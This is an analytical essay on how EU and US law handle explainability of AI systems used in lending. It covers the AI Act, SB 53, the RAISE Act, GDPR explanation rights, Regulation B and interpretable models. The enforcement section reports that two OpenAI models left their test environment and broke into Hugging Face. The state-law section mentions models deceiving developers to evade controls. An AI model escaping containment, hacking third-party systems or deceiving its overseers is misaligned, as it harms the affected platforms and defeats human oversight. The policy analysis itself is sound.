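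The USDA had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Two of its largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators need different skills for this kind of rule. Regulators also have to decide how detailed to make the rule, because a vague one is hard to enforce and a very specific one removes the flexibility that justified the approach. Private auditors can make up for a shortage of inspectors, but auditors whom the firm chooses and pays have some incentive to be lenient.

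Unlike a food regulator, who can eventually test the meat to find out whether the plans worked, an AI regulator would have no way to test whether a supplier's planning had improved anyone's understanding of its model. Later accidents may, however, reveal that it had not.

### What the EU requires of model makers

The EU's AI Act applies this approach on a large scale to general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to nearly all providers of these models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

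Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and attack.

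The technical documentation required by Annex XI includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters; the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices; where the data came from and how the provider selected it and checked it for bias; and the computing power and energy used. Providers of systemic-risk models also document their evaluation methods and results, their adversarial testing and any changes they made to the model's behaviour. Annex XII, the shorter list for companies that build on the model, covers much of the same general description, along with technical requirements, the maximum input size and the type and origin of the data.

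The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these lists into procedures. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The transparency chapter includes a model documentation form that marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or companies that build on the model. Under a separate chapter on safety and security, providers of systemic-risk models write a framework for managing four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each model, they also write a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

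| Record | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | From release, with further information normally within 14 days of a request |
| Summary of training content | The public | From release |
| Safety and security framework | AI Office | Within five business days of the provider confirming it |
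| Safety and security report on a model | AI Office | Normally by release |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Very little of this concerns how the model turns an input into an output. The closest requirement is in Annex XI, which calls for "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". A strict reading might require providers to explain what billions of individual numbers do, which nobody can, but the words "as applicable" leave them plenty of room to write something general. The Code's form suggests about 20 words for the architecture, and a provider can simply state that the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. The form also covers the rationale behind the developers' key decisions about training, but not the model's decisions about applicants.

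The safety chapter comes closer in its examples of possible safeguards, such as removing training data that might lead a model to write unfaithful reasoning and using new techniques to make written reasoning more transparent. But providers may choose other safeguards, and the chapter sets no measure of faithfulness.

In the loan case, the bank's validator would learn from these records how large the model is, how much text it can take in and roughly what data went into it. The validator could use this to plan tests, for example if the training data contained few documents like the bank's, but still could not tell the applicant why the model recommended refusal. The EU appears to have drafted the lists assuming that a provider can describe how it made a model even if it cannot explain how the model works. That assumption fairly reflects the current state of knowledge.

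### California and New York

The two main US state laws on the most advanced models rely more on publication. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect the model from theft. The law also requires them to follow the framework they publish.

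A large developer publishes a report when it releases a new model, describing the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizing the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. It regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

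Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law. Under that agreement, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

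Neither law requires a developer to explain a model's inner workings, and neither would do much for the refused loan applicant. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer there must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This duty depends indirectly on insight into the model, because a developer can report only the deception it detects.

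The US laws make more of a company's framework public than EU law does, so journalists and rivals can compare what the company promised with what it did. EU law gives officials more detailed records. Companies are probably more candid in a confidential document, but outsiders then have to trust the AI Office to read it carefully.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission now acts through the AI Office, which can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement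 Phase Begins*, 2026). The delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems does not directly affect these powers (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

An incident shortly before the start date put pressure on the Office. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If so, the incident reports had failed at one of their main purposes. But the news site Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so the complaint may have been about timing.

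The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor the use of their models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, after many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none at all. None of the questions she described was about how a model reaches its outputs.

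A company that ignores a formal request risks a fine after a second request. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also warned on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The reported action so far consists of questions and warnings, which is not surprising after four months. It doesn't yet show whether the Office can tell a good safety plan from a bad one.

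The Office is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, a small staff lowers $P_1$. If a provider sees a 1% chance that anyone will notice a missing risk assessment, a €15 million fine is an expected penalty of only €150,000, which could well be less than the assessment costs. The expected penalty is much higher for the largest companies, whose fines can reach 3% of turnover.

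Others can report problems to the Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain if it thinks the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The bank in the loan case could use this channel if its supplier refused to hand over the Annex XII information. A bank that depends on its supplier may hesitate to complain, but it has a better idea than the Office of which documents are missing. Whistleblowers also have a confidential channel.

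### Following every step and understanding nothing

A supplier could complete the Code's form, run the tests, write the safety report and answer every letter from EU regulators without learning why its model treats two similar applicants differently. The bank could file the supplier's documents, add its own and still not know why.

Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms may "simply go through the motions or game the system". One critic of HACCP thought that firms had little reason not to falsify their records. Firms may also leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find. The law relies on firms because they know about hidden dangers, but these are also the easiest to conceal. A model's supplier has an even larger information advantage over its regulator than a fish processor does.

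Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, adds that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies partly define. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. In her view, providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, so the Office can receive a complete file and still miss the judgements that mattered. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This seems a little too harsh on the Code, which asks providers to justify their view that the remaining risk is acceptable. But each provider sets its own levels of acceptable risk, and two companies' justifications may be hard to compare.

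Defenders of process rules can reply that records also create liability, as well as helping people understand a model, because a company can be held to what it wrote. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the EU can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. Before such rules, a company that had never tested for a hazard could stay silent, but now it has to run the test, admit that it didn't, or lie in a document that a whistleblower can contradict.

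Records also preserve evidence for later disputes. If the applicant sues two years after the refusal, the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model and the loan officer may have left. Under the Code, providers are to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the bank has also kept its own file, a court can establish which version the bank used, what instructions it gave the model and what tests it had seen. An expert might later apply a better interpretability method to the same version, but only if the supplier has kept the model itself, which the documentation duty does not guarantee.

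Finally, inspectors need records to inspect. Coglianese and Crum point out that nobody can audit an algorithm successfully without information about its training or operation. The review of 47 meat plants supports this argument as well as the objection. Inspectors could identify 42 incomplete hazard analyses, and see where plants had not thought through their hazards, only because the law had required the plants to write these analyses.

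The reply is persuasive about accountability but does not establish that records help anyone understand a model better. A process rule could partly address this by requiring suppliers to report directly on their understanding. Coglianese and Crum would have firms consider building human expertise into a model's training and explain whether and how they should, without ordering them to do it. A similar clause on interpretability could require a supplier to record which tools it had tried on the model, what it had learned about specific risks and what it still could not explain. The AI Office could check compliance without a validated metric, although it would need staff who could recognise an evasive answer.

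## The case for requiring explanations to the people affected

The records described so far pass between companies and officials, and the applicant whom the bank turned down never sees them. Many lawyers and consumer organisations argue that a bank or employer that relies on a model to reject someone owes that person reasons, however little anyone can measure about the model. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's national consumer organisations, calls such reasons the minimum that people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress.

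Supporters of this view don't think the lack of a validated metric is a serious obstacle. The laws they rely on use words such as "meaningful" and "specific", and judges regularly apply words like these. There is no validated metric for the reasons that human officials give either, but a judge who reviews a council's refusal of a building permit still asks whether the stated reasons give the owner something to respond to.

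Five provisions bear on the loan case, although no single lender would normally face all of them for one loan.

| Provision | Who gets the explanation | What the lender owes in the loan case | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The staff who use the system | Instructions that let officers interpret a recommendation | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The loan officer | The means to understand, question and override a recommendation | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
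| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant, on request | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear until 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The applicant, on request | How the system used the applicant's data to reach its result, if the decision counts as automated | Applies |
| US Regulation B | The applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | Applies, but the guidance on AI is gone |

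### A refusal over €10 a month

The leading judgment on the GDPR's right to an explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency claimed that the logic was a trade secret and went to court.

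The agency lost the case in 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it told her nothing more after the ruling. The score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

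The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

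The judges reached this conclusion without any technical measure. Some language versions of the GDPR stress that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important or intelligible. The judges compared them and treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered what the information is for. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and put their own point of view, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. A court can therefore test an explanation by asking whether the person who read it could challenge the decision.

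A letter that passes the test for the loan applicant might read:

> Our system compared your debts, income and time in your job with our lending criteria. It recommended refusal mainly because of your debts and your short time in the job. If your debts had been £11,000 instead of £18,000, and everything else had been the same, it would have recommended approval.

The bank could produce this by rerunning the application with different debts, without needing the model's parameters. Since complexity is no excuse, the supplier's refusal to reveal how its model works presumably isn't either. The letter should probably also mention chance. If the model recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs on the same file, the random selection is arguably part of the procedure the bank "actually applied", and an applicant would want to know about it.

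The word "actually" raises the problem of faithfulness again. The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The list would have let her check whether the agency had told the truth. The CJEU did not give her a general right to this material. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance.

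A judge can decide whether an explanation is "meaningful" without a metric, but may need an expert to find out whether it is also true. For a scorecard, the expert can redo the sum. For a language model, the expert would have to use the contested methods described earlier, and the bank's experts could dispute them. The judgment makes it much harder for a company to say nothing, but does less to stop it from giving a neat but misleading answer. The judgment also came more than five years after CK had won in Austria.

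The GDPR right may not cover the loan case. It reliably covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a loan officer signed this refusal. By analogy with the CJEU's 2023 ruling on credit scores, coverage depends largely on how strongly the officer relied on the model. The rule probably still applies if the officer approves nearly every recommendation within seconds. If the officer reads the documents and often disagrees with the model, the rule may not apply, and the applicant would then have to look elsewhere for reasons.

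### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't meet this requirement by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. By the same logic, saying that an AI system recommended refusal would not be enough.

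The official commentary on Regulation B gets around the lack of a unique explanation in a practical way. For a scorecard, it suggests that the lender find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The average can be that of applicants who only just passed, or that of all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant scores 10 points for debts and 5 for time in job, and the averages are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

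| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Time in job | 5 | 12 | 7 | 22 | 17 |

Debts are the main reason under the first comparison, and time in job is the main reason under the second. The answer depends on the baseline, a problem that also troubles researchers who test explanations. US law has accepted either answer for decades. The notice would probably list both reasons, since the commentary allows for up to about four, so the choice of average matters mostly for factors near the bottom of the list. Supporters of explanation duties can fairly cite the US experience as evidence that the law can require explanations before a perfect method exists.

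The resulting explanation gives little detail, though. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. A refused applicant can therefore learn which factor counted but not how much it would have to change. In the letter above, the size of the change needed was the information the applicant could most easily act on.

A language model also fits the scheme badly because it doesn't assign points to each factor. If the officer decides by judgement, the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed. An officer who has read only the model's summary and recommendation may not know which facts in the file produced them. The bank could copy reasons from the model's written reasoning, but these may not be what produced the recommendation.

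The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed this in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that a lender using AI may not simply choose the closest reason from the checklist on the agency's sample forms if that choice fails to give the real reason. For example, if the model marked an applicant down for shopping at particular kinds of store, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

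CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, and another on algorithmic scores in hiring, among the dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The circulars interpreted the law for enforcement agencies but did not create the duty to give specific reasons, so that duty survives. A court could still adopt the 2022 circular's reasoning, but lenders no longer face an official statement that an opaque model is no defence, and they can reasonably infer that the CFPB is less interested in the question.

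The agency has since amended Regulation B itself. According to the law firm Cooley's article *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the main changes took effect on 21 July 2026 and do not concern refusal notices. But one of them may make the notices less useful to some applicants. The new rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. An applicant who learned that the district had counted against the application would now find it harder to base a discrimination claim on that under the rule.

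### The AI Act's three duties and the missing standards

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act are about the people who operate a high-risk system. Article 13 has the general aim that deployers be able to interpret the system's output. It also requires the instructions for use to describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that a large language model has little such capacity to describe. The reply would be that the general aim has no such qualification, so if deployers can't interpret the output, the system fails Article 13 regardless of what its instructions contain.

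Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The loan officer must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to defer to a machine, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. This could require something more practical than a theory of the model's inner workings. For an officer with a few minutes per file, the most useful tool might be a link from each claim in the model's summary to the line of the bank statement it came from. The officer could then see that the summary had listed a £300 rent payment as a loan repayment, without learning anything about the model's parameters.

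Harmonised standards were supposed to turn these articles into specifications. In its 2023 request to the European standards bodies, the Commission asked for design solutions that let users understand a system's output and use it appropriately, and for specifications of what the instructions should contain. The bodies addressed this in a draft, prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and human oversight. Once the EU has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. But it is much easier for a standard to specify which documents, logs and controls officers get than how much they should understand.

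The European Union postponed the duties on high-risk systems in its amending regulation of July 2026. It gave the late standards as a main reason, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Most of these duties had been due to start in August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

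Courts have applied the GDPR's vague wording since 2018, while the equally vague Article 13 had to wait for standards, probably because its wording has to be applied at a different stage. A judge in a GDPR case reviews one explanation already given to one person. A provider under Article 13 has to declare in advance that its system is transparent enough for all the deployers who will use it, and may have to redesign the system if an authority later disagrees. Vague wording is harder to apply in the second situation, so the argument that courts can manage without a metric is stronger for rights that people claim after a decision than for conditions that a product must meet before its release.

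Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply to a loan refusal that a loan officer signed.

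Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The two laws therefore complement each other fairly well in principle. The GDPR covers an applicant whose officer merely passed on the model's recommendation, and Article 86 covers one whose officer seriously considered it. However, a commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect given the existing GDPR right.

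The bank would at least have to disclose that a language model had summarised the documents and recommended refusal, and that the officer had agreed. It might also have to explain why the model recommended refusal, depending on what counts as a "main element". BEUC argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, which uses the same word for a similar purpose. This is plausible, but a court could also conclude that legislators wanted less detail about the model when a person had made the decision.

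It is unclear whether the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies yet. Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). The later amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August as planned, so, read literally, it has given loan applicants the right since then. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision classifying lending systems as high-risk was postponed. A bank can therefore argue that no lending system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already includes assessments of creditworthiness. The bank's argument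 seems somewhat stronger, because it is odd to treat a system as high-risk before the rules on what is high-risk apply.

The exemption for existing systems is a further problem, and it may last much longer than the delay. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems later undergo significant design changes. "Operators" includes deployers, and the provision makes no exception for Article 86. A bank that launches its lending system in November 2027 and doesn't change the design might never owe an explanation under the Act. The exemption probably won't last for a system built on a supplier's language model, since suppliers keep retiring old versions and a new model could well count as a significant change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems don't change.

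Applicants will also need somewhere to complain. BEUC proposes that consumers first ask for an explanation, then complain to a market surveillance authority if the explanation suggests a breach. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that for banks this will generally be a national authority, because the amendment keeps financial institutions' systems outside the remit of the EU's AI Office. In summer 2026, about a year after the deadline for designating authorities, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only five countries had fully notified the Commission of their contact points and three more had done so provisionally.

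BEUC also wants guidelines that encourage banks to explain without waiting for a request, and that require them to give reasons promptly if they refuse. The first proposal matters because people can't ask about a system they have never heard of. The Act includes a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, but that duty is in one of the postponed sections.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

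Article 14 depends partly on the assumption that someone who understands a model's output will catch more of its errors. Researchers have tested this assumption, and the results are mostly discouraging.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. A good model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations could have revealed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features,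 but they did not reliably keep clinicians from being misled.

More information can make errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better than people who saw a black box. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. A loan officer could similarly pass a test on how a model works and still approve its worst recommendations.

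Explanations do help in some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The results suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces blind reliance when it makes a hard task much easier to check. The links to bank statements described above would make checking much easier, but with a paragraph about how the model generally weighs debts, the officer would still have to read the whole file to find a mistake.

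Language models' explanations are fluent whether or not they are right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si, Goyal, Wu and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and faster, but they relied too heavily on wrong explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 308 people, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

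Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The models in these experiments are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily help the officer, who may become less alert as errors get rarer.

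Explanations also have an uneven record on discrimination. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied people who guessed occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. When the explanation highlighted words obviously linked to gender, people overrode recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. An explanation that named the applicant's district might therefore make an officer wary, while one that named "irregular income" might conceal the same bias.

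*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. These averages cover very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so a well-designed explanation might still help loan officers. But the findings are a good reason not to assume that requiring explanations will by itself improve decisions.

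### What the applicant gains if accuracy does not improve

Most of these experiments measured whether people using a model made better judgements. Supporters of a right to explanation can reply that this is a test of Article 14, and that Article 86 and the GDPR have a different purpose. An applicant reads the bank's letter to find out whether she has grounds to challenge its decision.

BEUC supports this with another CJEU ruling, *Ligue des droits humains*, about a man the authorities had barred from an event. The court held that a person needs enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. An explanation can serve this purpose even if it persuades the applicant to give up. An applicant refused because of debts she knows are real can avoid the expense of a court case and reduce the debts, while one refused because of a loan she repaid last year can send the bank the receipt.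 BEUC also expects the prospect of such challenges to deter companies from using criteria they would not want to defend.

Vredenburgh (2022) argues more generally in *The Right to Explanation* that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to plan around the rules that institutions apply to them and to hold those institutions responsible when they misapply the rules. People who are given no reasons have to accept whatever happens to them. This interest is close to what many people in this debate mean by dignity, and it would still matter if a bank could prove that its unexplained decisions were more accurate than its explained ones.

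Some evidence suggests that people affected by automated decisions value explanations. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues showed 267 people imaginary loan decisions. Explanations improved people's opinion of the information they had received, and the chance to contest the decision improved their opinion of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either. This supports BEUC's wish to connect explanation with complaint, since each seems to add something the other doesn't. But the participants had no real loan at stake, and the experiment measured only how fair the process seemed to them. There has been much less experimental work on how often people who receive an explanation go on to appeal and how often they win, which would be more useful to know.

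Feelings of fairness are also a risky goal. Eiband, Buschek, Kremer and Hussmann (2019) report in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that explanations with no real content produced levels of trust similar to those from genuine ones. A bank could please its applicants with letters that explain nothing. Concern for applicants' dignity doesn't justify such letters, and if anything counts against them. An applicant given a false reason is arguably worse off than one given none, because she will spend her appeal arguing about her debts when the model's decision was based on her district.

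One way to protect the applicant is to treat the bank's stated reason as a commitment as well as a description. Suppose the bank's letter gives debts of £18,000 as the reason for refusal, and the applicant shows that the model counted one loan twice. The bank should then have to correct the figure and decide again, and if it still refuses, give a reason consistent with the first letter. A court can enforce this by comparing the two letters, without any theory of how the model works. A promise to approve the application if her debts were £11,000 is easier still to enforce, because she can reapply once she has reduced them to that amount.

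An explanation gives the applicant something definite to use against the bank, but it doesn't reveal a reason the bank has left out, such as her district. She is unlikely to discover the omission from her own file, whereas the bank's validator or the supervisor could test for it by changing only the district in a few thousand applications and seeing whether the decisions change.

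## The case for allowing only models that can be read

A refused applicant would have less reason to doubt the bank's letter if the bank had used a model that anyone could check. Some researchers want the law to require such models for important decisions. The best-known argument for this is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019.

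Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could use it instead of the original, so it has to be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of applicants, nobody knows which ones. An imitation can also match the original's answers but calculate them differently. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. In that case, the journalists had found a real pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS produced them.

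Her other complaints would hold even if explanations were good. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. For a model with three entries, it is about 3%. People also struggle to combine an opaque score with facts from outside the file. A loan officer who hears that an applicant's job has just become permanent can check whether a scorecard's points already reflect this, but would have to guess whether a language model's recommendation does.

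For a regulator, the attraction is that the rule names a kind of model and needs no score for faithfulness, because the model is its own explanation. A clause might read:

> A lender may use a model to recommend approval or refusal only if the whole model fits on one page and a member of staff can recompute any result by hand.

An inspector could check this requirement fairly quickly, and the bank could not meet it by picking a flattering explanation method. Bordt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they considered how much freedom banks have over explanations. Some financial supervisors already restrict opaque models for certain purposes.

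Rudin's own two proposals are milder than this clause. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable model performs equally well. The other would allow black boxes but require organisations to report how accurate readable models are.

### Which models count, and how big they can get

A short decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions. Scorecards can be short too, and one that Rudin reproduces for reoffending has just five lines, including a point for two or more prior arrests and a point off for release at 40 or older. An additive model is a more flexible scorecard:

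$$\text{score} = b + f_1(\text{debts}) + f_2(\text{time in job}) + f_3(\text{income}) + \dots$$

Here *b* is a fixed starting score and each *f* is a curve that the bank can print. The curve for debts might be nearly flat up to £10,000 and steep after that. To get the score, a reader finds the applicant's place on each curve and adds the heights to *b*. Some versions also have a surface for each pair of factors, so that high debts can count for more when the applicant's job is new.

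Any of these models can grow until nobody can read it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. An additive model with 20 factors and every possible pair of them has 20 curves and 190 surfaces. Doctors who need a rule at the bedside set much tighter limits. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, a paper on children with torso injuries, considered only rules with fewer than 10 logical steps.

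Size also matters when a computer builds the model. Rudin describes algorithms that look for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

where size might be the number of rules, and λ is how much accuracy the designer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The data don't determine λ. A legislator who wrote "one page" or "ten rules" into law would be making the same kind of choice, so the approach does rely on a measure of readability, just a very rough one. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods and used stand-ins such as tree size. They found no consistent, objective way to compare readability between different kinds of model, so they couldn't say whether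 a tree with 12 endpoints is easier to read than six curves.

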